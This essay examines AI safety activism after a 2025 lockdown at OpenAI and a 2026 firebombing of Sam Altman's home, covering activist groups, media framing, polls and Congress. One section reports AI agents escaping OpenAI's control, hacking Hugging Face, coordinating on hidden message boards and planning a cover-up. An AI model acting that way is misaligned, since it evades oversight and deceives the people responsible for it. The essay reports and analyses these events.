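Stop AI grew out of a disagreement over such rules. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had both been involved in PauseAI, but they wanted to break the law, for example by chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman. The two men founded Stop AI in 2024. Reichstadter later held a hunger strike outside the headquarters of Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and went to jail in December 2025 for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

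The groups' demands also differ, but they separated over tactics. Kirchner once argued that PauseAI might seem radical to people who work in technology but not to the general public, and that even stopping development of human-level AI altogether was not a radical demand.

### The lockdown at OpenAI

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside their offices. Callers had told the police that a man was threatening to go to several of the company's offices to "murder people". An internal OpenAI message attributed the threat to someone "from StopAI" who had visited its premises before. The company advised employees to remove their badges when they left and avoid clothes with its logo. A senior member of its security team wrote that there was no sign of an active threat, and no attack followed.

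The man was Kirchner, who had posted just before four that morning that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Stop AI said that earlier in the week he had assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's money, and that he had made statements renouncing nonviolence. It said it had expelled him, told the police that he might be a danger to AI developers and alerted security staff at the major AI companies, but knew of no specific threat. Kirchner was still missing in mid-April 2026, so his intentions are known only from other people's accounts.

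OpenAI's message linked Kirchner to Stop AI hours after he announced that he was leaving it. PauseAI US also felt it had to respond, although it had removed him from its group before Stop AI existed. It said that the two groups were completely separate and did not work together, but disclosed that it had organised a protest with him in February 2024, when he was campaigning under the name "No AGI".

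Some commentators blamed the movement's ideas more than its members. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* used the lockdown to argue for examining how abstract fears of technology turn into threats against the people building it. "Doomer" is a mocking word for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. The next episode brought this argument a much larger audience.

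### The attack on Altman's home

At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to an exterior gate. Security guards put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. The authorities say Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn down the building. Police arrested him there.

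Prosecutors say the man charged in the attack on Sam Altman's home was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors. *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (Associated Press, published by Newsmax, 2026) states that his writings described AI as a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction".

He faces state and federal prosecutions. California has charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. Those charges carry sentences from 19 years to life. The federal charges are for destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. They carry maximum sentences of 20 and 10 years respectively, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026).

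Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime, at best", according to KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, called it a "targeted attack". Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May. Ward then said he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the dangers of AI and had acted during a mental health crisis, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026).

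At a hearing on 8 July, Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a court suspends a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment, but that the defence was not pursuing this for now. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August. By late October the defendant, who is presumed innocent, had pleaded not guilty to the federal charges as well, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026).

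It is not certain that the attacker acted alone. In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him. The call is slight evidence of a plot, but calling him a lone attacker would be premature because the police had not settled the matter.

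Altman responded within hours, before the authorities had described the suspect's writings. He posted a photograph of his husband and young son, hoping to evoke empathy, and suggested that a critical profile in The New Yorker that week might have contributed to the attack. He called the profile "incendiary", then withdrew the word, saying he had chosen it badly after a "tough day". He wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives" and urged the AI industry to tone down its rhetoric, but he also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". The court filings attribute the attack to hatred of AI and do not support his suggestion about the profile. Over the following days, many commentators also looked for somebody's words to explain the violence.

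### How the attack became attached to PauseAI and Stop AI

The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), a news article updated several times, shows how the suspect came to be linked with PauseAI. The original version gave no information about the attacker. On 12 April, the heading of an update described the suspect as "likely a Pause AI follower". The update cited his essays about human extinction and his messages on PauseAI's server on Discord, a chat platform. In one message, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A second update that day carried PauseAI's denial that he was one of its activists. The article's main headline now mentions only his fear of extinction, but the earlier description remains further down.

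PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect had joined its public server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. It said he had no role in the group and had not taken part in its campaigns or events. None of his messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI condemned the attack and banned him. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, but stopped once colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

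The denial and the label "follower" do not quite contradict each other, since anyone who reads a group's public server follows it the way people follow accounts on social media. Readers may still take the word to mean a disciple, especially in a report about a firebombing, and PauseAI had no way to prevent that. Elmore said she was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and landed to questions about a man she had no reason to connect closely with her group. She told Goldman that the group was "really smeared with a connection to this event".

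On the day of the attack, Stop AI said that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody who had ever been associated with the group was involved (Common Dreams, 2026). On 14 April it had to add that Moreno-Gama had joined its public online forum several months earlier, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" After a firm "yes", he stopped posting there. The first statement may have been honest, since a small group might not remember a newcomer who barely spoke. The exchange also reflects well on the moderators, but opponents could easily present the disclosure as an admission.

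Other reports ignored important distinctions. On 13 April, Fortune (2026) called the suspect a 20-year-old "AI doomer" in a headline, a label that could also describe a computer scientist who has never been to a protest. Two days later, Goldman's article for the same magazine distinguished PauseAI from Stop AI, and both groups from the suspect. Fortune's readers may have seen only one of the articles, or only the headlines.

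### The argument about rhetoric

Critics could fault these groups for their rhetoric even if Moreno-Gama belonged to neither. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people "even without explicit calls for violence". She pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore stressed to activists how little time might remain before human extinction, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She acknowledged that Elmore never advocated violence.

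Weiss-Blatt blames PauseAI for its own message, which is a different charge from stigma by association. If she is right, expelling every dangerous member would not help, and calm researchers who warn of extinction would share the responsibility. In the terms of the old forum debate, she thinks the agenda is dangerous even when the tactics are mild.

Jordyn Abrams, a researcher on extremism, also wants less apocalyptic rhetoric, though she thinks AI leaders must be open about the risks of their technology. Those leaders have given some of the same warnings as the activists. In 2023 Altman signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A frightened person could have found the idea that AI might cause human extinction in the public remarks of Altman, whose house was attacked, so it is hard to hold PauseAI in particular responsible for that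 idea.

PauseAI argues that without organised, peaceful movements, desperate people would be isolated, with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said that nonviolent organising was all the more important because it gave people "something other than violence to do". Moreno-Gama's case does not clearly support either side. He had access to a peaceful movement for two years but took no part in its events, and both groups' moderators warned him about violence. Those warnings evidently did not prevent whatever happened on 10 April, but nobody knows how many other people such groups have calmed down.

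Broader evidence is also limited. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites research that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. Fear could make people more accepting of violence, or people who already distrust institutions could be more inclined both to fear technology and to support violence. The research also concerns fear of technology in general, which people can develop without hearing from an AI safety group.

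### Whether it was terrorism

The federal prosecutor, Craig Missakian, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had acted to change public policy or coerce officials. Newsmax left out that condition when it quoted him as saying "We will treat this as an act of domestic terrorism". US law defines domestic terrorism but does not make it a separate crime, and the charges announced that day were for explosives and a firearm.

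*Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examines the record of violence against AI and how new terrorist causes emerge. According to Exame, the analysis defines terrorism as violence by people outside government who intend to kill and to advance a political aim by intimidating or coercing a wider audience. It counts the attack on Altman's home and a shooting in Indianapolis four days earlier as terrorism. But it found no connection between the two, no organisation directing them and no sign that independent attackers were influencing one another.

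Both classifications depend on intent, which is still in dispute. Moreno-Gama's lawyer says he was psychotic and did not want to hurt anyone, and the police have not identified the Indianapolis gunman. A think tank can reasonably classify an attack before trial, but its classification should not count as a finding of guilt.

The CSIS study gives some support to PauseAI's argument about peaceful alternatives. According to the study, violence is more likely when people conclude that elections and protests cannot work. It cites the African National Congress, where some members formed an armed wing in 1961 after the South African government banned the organisation. It also notes that protests against nuclear power and weapons during the Cold War remained mostly peaceful. It advises the authorities to watch for coordination, imitation and open support for violence, and not to treat peaceful opposition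 to AI as a sign of radicalisation.

In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) of the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) describes the attack as one more step in a quiet escalation of anti-technology violence. He says that more people and groups have adopted anti-technology extremist views over the past fifteen years, but that earlier attacks on individuals attracted less attention because few were lethal and the targets were less prominent. His other recent examples include suspected anarchist sabotage of electrical facilities in France and a power cut in Berlin. The extremists he studies regard technology as a single machine that people must dismantle. An AI safety group that wants companies to test their models, or even to stop building one kind of system, has a very different aim.

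Lubrano says that nobody has compiled a comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, and that existing records often misclassify them. Even Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who between 1978 and 1996 attacked people he associated with modern technology, is often classified as an environmentalist. If AI safety becomes the default category for anti-technology violence, its advocates could be linked to attackers in the way environmentalists have been linked to Kaczynski. Lubrano argues that groups seeking regulation should not be mistaken for extremists, and according to a Lowy Institute article, PauseAI and Stop AI reflect genuine public concern.

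### Fear of extinction and anger over data centres

The Indianapolis shooting had no known connection with AI safety. Early on 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of city councillor Ron Gibson's home while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. Neither was hurt. A note left at the house read "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning for a $500 million data centre in Gibson's district. Gibson publicly supported the project, but many residents opposed it because of its water and energy use and the pollution it might cause. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) points out that only one of the project's many critics turned to violence.

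| Episode | Apparent grievance | Known link to AI safety groups |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to OpenAI employees, November 2025 | Superintelligence | Suspect co-founded Stop AI, which expelled him that week |
| Shooting in Indianapolis, 6 April 2026 | A local data centre | None |
| Attack on Altman's home, 10 April 2026 | Human extinction | Suspect posted on the public forums of PauseAI and Stop AI |

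Someone who objects to a data centre may think that AI is useless, which is nearly the opposite of thinking it could overpower humanity. Stopping one building would satisfy that person but do little for someone worried about AI overpowering humanity. Yet The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, treated both April attacks as part of the same shift by anti-AI extremists from sabotaging property such as driverless cars to targeting individuals. This grouping may be useful for protecting officials and executives, but it is misleading for judging the reputation of AI safety advocates, because it can link them to a shooting by someone who may never have heard of their cause.

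Some people hold more than one of these grievances. Kirchner had said that life would not be worth living if AI took people's jobs and replaced them in making scientific discoveries, which is a fear about work and purpose as much as survival. Neither April attack appears to have been about jobs. Other opponents object to military uses or surveillance, and by early September vandals had destroyed more than 240 AI-equipped cameras that read number plates, according to the CSIS study. The study also found white supremacists in Michigan and Texas adding antisemitic messages to campaigns against data centres. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* describes anti-technology extremism as having no single ideology or organisation, and warns that two incidents do not establish a unified movement.

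### Police and companies watching activists

Law enforcement agencies do use a single label, "anti-tech violent extremism", and WIRED reported on their monitoring of it in May 2026. Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026), a summary of that report, says the agencies' list of suspicious activities includes watching AI data centres, which local campaigners and journalists might do for ordinary reasons. According to da Costa, in *Why the FBI Now Sees “AI Criticism” as Domestic Terrorism*, the documents run to more than 1,000 pages and also cover peaceful protesters. That headline goes too far, because agencies can monitor critics without classing their criticism as terrorism.

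Private firms sell similar warnings. The American Prospect (2026) described a presentation by RANE, a risk intelligence company, in which an analyst said that some anti-technology and environmental protest groups had a history of moving from protest to violent extremism. The presenters also discussed monitoring "online chatter". A client who knows little about these groups could think worse of all of them, even though the analyst said "some".

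In September, the same magazine reported that Anthropic was building a predictive system to track activists opposed to advanced AI. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* says the evidence included an advertisement for an intelligence specialist whose duties would include identification and tracking. The advertisement shows what Anthropic wants to do, but it doesn't establish what the company has built or whom it watches. AI companies have good reason to look for threats after the events in San Francisco. A legal expert quoted in the article feared that companies would feel pressure to report too many people to the police, including some who posed no danger.

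Lawful activists would be the easiest to report, just as the public wing of the campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences was the easiest for the British authorities to catch. PauseAI US tells the authorities about its protests in advance, while neither the police nor Stop AI could find Kirchner.

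## How AI safety advocates stand with the public and policymakers after the attack

The forum commenter feared that radicals would make AI safety lose the respect it was starting to win from policymakers and AI researchers. Advocates later won much of that respect by advising governments in private. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists President Biden's executive order of October 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Act among the results. Policymakers' interest then declined for reasons unrelated to violence. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes how a campaign led by IBM and Meta caused some lawmakers to tone down their warnings. Representative Ted Lieu, who had called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI a year earlier, was no longer convinced that Congress had to crack down on it. Whittlestone,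 in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, points to the change from Britain's "AI Safety Summit" in 2023 to the "AI Action Summit" in Paris in early 2025, where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

Attitudes toward AI safety cooled unevenly. At a House hearing on competition with China, Representative Jill Tokuda called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. But AI safety already had a reputation problem in Washington before the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home, because of its ties to effective altruism (EA). Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes a former Biden official who told Politico that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil".

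The attack did not immediately end lawmakers' interest. That same month, a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI at which Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". According to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), many members were worried about Mythos, an AI model that Anthropic had released only to selected customers because of its hacking ability. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, was one of the speakers and had also testified at the earlier hearing on China. The subcommittee may have invited him before the attack, so his presence is only weak evidence that advocates kept their access.

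People in AI safety quickly condemned the attack, but some members of the public applauded it. Transformer quotes social media users who joked about it or asked how to contribute to the suspect's bail. These comments are a poor guide to public opinion, but they suggest that some people were angrier at AI executives than at the person who attacked one.

### Polls on regulation

Large majorities of Americans wanted AI regulated both before and after April 2026. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose to keep the rules.

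The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, two months after the attack. Of these, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. These figures probably overstate how strongly people hold these views, because people tend to agree with survey statements and few would object to an off switch if nobody mentioned its possible drawbacks.

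In other survey questions, people chose between two policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and preferred the standards to a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. But when the choice was between the ban and no regulation, they chose the ban by 63% to 17%.

Support for a ban therefore depends heavily on the other options in the question, which makes it hard to compare polls from different months. In September, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, cited a poll by the progressive think tank Data for Progress in which about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban on superintelligence, according to WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026). That figure is not directly comparable with the 21% who supported a ban in June, because the June question offered safety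 standards as an alternative and asked about a ban on anything more powerful than current systems, which would cover far more than superintelligence.

Two other polls became public that autumn. David Shor, a pollster at Blue Rose Research, found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results in his newsletter. The Associated Press-NORC Center found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, as reported by Wright (2026), in *America Hates AI. Why Aren't Democrats Doing Anything About It?*

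| Poll | When and whom | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | April–May 2025, 3,128 US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it quickly with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Whether the most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch | 86% agree, 6% disagree |
| Same survey | Same | Mandatory standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% |
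| Data for Progress | Cited 14 September 2026, Americans | An immediate ban on superintelligence | About 70% for, 25% against |
| Blue Rose Research | September 2026, voters | How likely it is that AI could threaten humanity's survival | 64% very or somewhat likely |
| AP-NORC | Reported October 2026, US adults | The speed of AI development | 64% too quick |

AI was not a priority for most voters, despite worry about it. Even after a surge of attention in September, it ranked 22nd of 39 issues in importance in Shor's polling, about level with crime.

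### Support for regulation is not trust in advocates

None of these questions measures what people think of AI safety groups. A voter can want an off switch for AI and still think PauseAI's members are cranks, just as many people like environmentalism but dislike environmentalists. Someone else might admire AI safety researchers but oppose a ban because they think it would let China take the lead.

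Polls about trust have mostly covered politicians and AI companies rather than AI safety advocates. In an NBC News poll described by Wright, 44% of adults trusted neither the Democratic nor the Republican establishment to handle AI responsibly. Mowshowitz describes polling in which the heads of AI companies were even less popular than politicians as holders of power. This distrust may leave room for independent advocates, but it doesn't show that the public trusts those advocates. YouGov asks about PETA by name, but no pollster appears to have published results for named AI safety groups from both before and after the attack.

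Such a poll might also find few people with an opinion. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that the usual public response to the field was "Who are you guys?" Little-known AI safety groups are like the obscure politicians in Bless and Schwarz's prediction. Most people could get their first impression of these groups from a report about a firebombing or from a respected scientist.

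### The incidents and the resignation that reached Congress

Congress's mood changed because of the behaviour of AI systems. In late July, OpenAI reported that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped its control during a test and hacked the technology company Hugging Face. A fuller investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the hack on hidden message boards and planned a cover-up, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own agents. More than 1,300 computer scientists then called on the industry to slow down and the government to intervene, according to Sanger and Volz's *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*.

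Some politicians acted before the most famous warning. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues asked House Speaker Mike Johnson in a letter to hold hearings where AI executives would testify under oath. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause in advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as siding with the "doomers".

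Five days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months there, giving up his shares. He wrote on X that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for action. Lieu, whose worries had seemed to ease two years earlier, was now promoting a bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said on television, "This is scary stuff" (*Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times).

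Policymakers also listened to established safety organisations. The heads of METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour, testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI. An observer quoted by Mowshowitz thought that most senators understood the technical concerns and that the hearing was strongly bipartisan. The observer shared the witnesses' worries and was delighted with the hearing, so this account may be generous.

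Republican leaders in Congress showed little urgency, and President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "HOAX". One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, was wrong, and that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. The forum commenter had feared a similar reaction, but the lawmaker was responding to Coxon's prediction, not to anyone's tactics, and still supported a special committee on AI.

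Some in the forum debate had also feared that AI researchers would turn against anyone who wanted to slow their work. But wanting to slow AI down no longer makes someone an outsider in the field. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies endorsed finding ways to "pace" advanced AI development in July 2026, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI later did too. This doesn't mean they expect disaster. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun*, another Wall Street Journal report, called the view that AI will cause human extinction a fringe opinion among industry experts.

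### A radical demand made by lawful means

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a good test of the forum reply's distinction between tactics and agenda. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, which would cost the industry more than almost any other demand. But they campaign by ordinary means: their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a speaking tour, lawful protests and meetings with politicians, including one with Sanders at their institute in Berkeley in February 2026.

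Soares said he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. After Coxon resigned, Soares had a meeting planned with one representative in Washington, and about six members of Congress came through the room asking how much time was left and what they should do, according to Matt Stieb's report in Intelligencer. The account rests on Soares's own recollection, but his book sales also point to a sudden rise in interest. His publisher told him that he had sold more books in one day that week than he usually sold in a week.

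Mowshowitz writes that the book persuaded Casar directly of the danger of extinction. Casar himself told Wright that AI became his top issue in 2025, when he was up at night with his newborn first child and thinking about the child's future. He then told his staff to concentrate on "mass unemployment, mass surveillance, and mass destruction". Both accounts can be true, since a book can supply an argument to someone who already has a reason to worry. Casar had also been challenging AI companies over jobs and prices, so he was easier to persuade than a typical member of Congress.

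On 23 September, Sanders and Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the term to include systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and those capable of disempowering humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place. Casar told WYSO that the bill "isn't bold" and was just common sense.

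In this case, the people with the radical demand reached policymakers directly instead of just making moderates look reasonable. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, groups with a radical agenda lost support. But what happened in autumn 2026 suggests that unpopularity may matter less when a group only needs to convince a few legislators, and that a demand can stop sounding radical when events seem to support it.

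Moderates may also have benefited. On 15 September, Casar previewed his bill at a conference hosted by the Future of Life Institute, to vigorous applause. Lori Trahan, another Democrat, promoted a milder bill at the same event, which she had written with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* reports that she presented it as a small step everyone could support. The setting made the two bills easy to contrast, but nothing shows that the comparison won her any votes. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the AI industry, had already praised Trahan and Obernolte's bipartisanship in August, before Casar's bill was on the agenda.

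By December, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, had proposed his own legislation to slow advanced AI, a milder measure than a ban. Safety experts objected that his proposal would still allow dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

Soares had been making his case for years and told the Journal that "the message never broke containment until now", so the success of Soares and Casar does not prove that a calm person with an alarming opinion will get a hearing. Whittlestone had predicted that an AI incident could revive political interest, and had advised advocates to have proposals ready. When the incident came, Soares had already published an argument that a busy legislator could read.

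Who gave the warning may also have mattered. Coxon's warning was about as extreme as Soares's, but Coxon had helped to build the systems he was warning about. A researcher who gives up shares in an AI company does not fit the activist stereotype that put readers off in Bashir and colleagues' experiments. That may be one reason critics tried to connect Coxon to an activist network.

### The campaign against AI safety groups

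Within days of Coxon's resignation, critics attacked the groups behind the warnings. Some allies of the Trump administration and the technology industry suggested that nonprofits had worked with him on his exit to win favourable regulations. Coxon told the Journal that he had consulted others who had left AI companies, but that the decision was his own.

Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* presents the most hostile version of the critics' case. It claims that Amodei wants a cartel in which expensive rules shut out smaller competitors and like-minded safety groups act as inspectors. It accuses Dustin Moskovitz, a major Democratic donor and early Anthropic investor, of giving vast sums to "AI-doom institutions". It also cites Vance, who suggested that the companies' calls for regulation might be a "Trojan horse" for protecting themselves.

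In the newsletter Model Republic, Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on AI companies' conduct, investigated who was spreading such claims. He used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. Each became much more common right after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups that the AI industry supports, including Leading the Future.

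This is good evidence that people with a stake in the outcome promoted the criticism, but weaker evidence that they coordinated, because many people would have reacted to such a widely read resignation at the same time anyway. Johnston searched for accounts that were spreading the criticism, so his sample can't be used to estimate what share of all critics had industry ties. He is on one side of the dispute himself, though he acknowledges that AI safety groups are well funded and deserve scrutiny, and that some prominent critics had no known link to the industry.

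The campaign had the organised opponents that Scott Alexander's account of the weak man requires, but many of the attacks, such as the accusation that a major donor has a conflict of interest, concerned the centre of the movement rather than an unrepresentative member. Other critics did use the movement's fringes. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) recounts abusive experiments and racist ideas in the rationalist community, the Bay Area circle that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, and argues that this history matters now that the community's alumni want the public's trust. Questions about the culture of people who seek influence over government are reasonable, but this history is weak evidence about an AI safety researcher who never belonged to that community, and no evidence about whether AI agents hacked Hugging Face.

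Even friendly coverage can make a whole group look like its oddest member. A Marketplace reporter visited a picnic in San Francisco in the autumn and carefully described the range of opinion, from a software worker who wanted better cybersecurity to a protest organiser who wanted advanced AI development to stop. The organiser said he now crossed the road in front of moving cars because the seconds he saved were worth the risk. The reporter said "that kind of thing" sometimes gets "this crowd" called doomers, although only one person at the picnic had described doing it.

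### The critics' best case

The most persuasive criticism concerns conflicts of interest, and people inside AI safety have made it too. In a survey of 17 experts about two years before the attack, METR researcher Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said outsiders would find it hard to trust the movement's stated motives when acting on them so often led to the same results as seeking power. Both remarks appear in Transformer's account.

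Several critics on the left reached a similar conclusion without wanting to protect the industry from regulation. Stoller (2026) argues in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that letting AI companies decide how they are governed is a more immediate danger than extinction. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they are spending so much money, and that the government could use existing laws. Greenwood (2026) complains in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* that funders pay eccentric theorists instead of people experienced in making technology safe. She compares the theorists to drone researchers who ignore collisions with passenger jets and study the risk that dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones.

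Greenwood's joke became less funny in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Her point about expertise still holds, because knowing that a danger is real does not make someone good at writing regulations. Mowshowitz objects to the argument about company finances, saying that companies seeking publicity from fears of extinction would not discourage their employees from discussing them, and that worried employees would not have to resign to speak freely. The objection is fair in Coxon's case, but Hubinger and Marks spoke publicly while still at Anthropic.

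The critics' concerns also don't always count against the more radical advocates. The suspicion of self-interest falls most heavily on moderates who work closely with AI companies. Anthropic would be unlikely to seek a ban on superintelligence to protect its business. Casar rejected relying only on auditors paid by AI companies and called for a federal agency instead, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*.

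Association with the AI industry had also become a liability for politicians. More than 170 current and former Democratic campaign workers urged their party's leaders to refuse money from Leading the Future and a similar fund. Wright says that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had reportedly decided not to give Leading the Future the $50 million they had promised.

Critics said surprisingly little about violence in their September campaign. Techdirt and Nirit Weiss-Blatt had already blamed apocalyptic rhetoric for radicalising people, and Johnston found critics trying to associate regulation with "extremism and partisan politics". But the criticism he describes was mainly about money, ideology and effective altruism, and Dossier's long list of accusations does not mention the firebombing. Critics may have thought that accusations about donors would persuade more people, or may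 have been reluctant to accuse a large part of Congress of sympathising with terrorists. The evidence is only a few articles and one collection of tweets, so others may have brought up the firebombing, but it was not the obvious favourite among critics.

### Why the attack's effect is hard to isolate

AI safety advocates had better access to Congress in September 2026 than in March, so their standing did not collapse, but the attack may still have hurt it. To use invented numbers, if the attack reduced trust in safety groups by three percentage points and the later hacks and warnings raised it by ten, polls would show only the net gain of seven. Without the attack, more lawmakers might have come to Soares's meeting, or come sooner.

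In Shor's polling, AI's importance to voters rose as much in the week after Coxon resigned as it had in the whole previous year, which included the attack. That doesn't show how the attack affected activists' reputation, because an attack could change opinions of activists without making anyone care more about AI.

The effect could also differ between groups. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, received several donations from individuals in the week of the resignation, including one of $40,000, according to the Journal. It normally relies on grants. PauseAI, which had been named in reports about the firebombing, could have lost supporters at the same time, and that loss would not show up in Palisade's donations or a national poll on off switches.

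The Barcelona study suggests that better evidence could have come from a poll about named AI safety groups that was already under way in early April. Researchers could then have compared answers from just before and just after the attack. Even so, the effect of the firebombing would have been hard to separate from that of the news about Mythos that month, because both gave people a reason to think about AI danger, though only the firebombing gave them a reason to distrust the people warning about it.

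## What moderate groups can do about radicals

Moderate groups have little control over what radicals do, but they can decide whether to distance themselves from them. Political scientist Devashree Gupta, who classified movements by which faction gains, modelled this decision in 2002 as a game, a sequence of choices in which each side's result depends on what the other does.

### Gupta's model

The moderates first choose whether to distinguish themselves clearly from the radicals or let the movement look united. The authorities they are lobbying then make concessions or refuse. If the authorities refuse, the result depends on whether they are strong enough to suppress the movement.

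| Moderates | Authorities | Result for moderates | Result for radicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Concede | Gain | Lose |
| Separate | Refuse, and are strong | Lose | Lose |
| Separate | Refuse, and are weak | Lose | Gain |
| Stay together | Concede | Gain | Gain |
| Stay together | Refuse, and are strong | Lose | Lose |
| Stay together | Refuse, and are weak | Gain | Gain |

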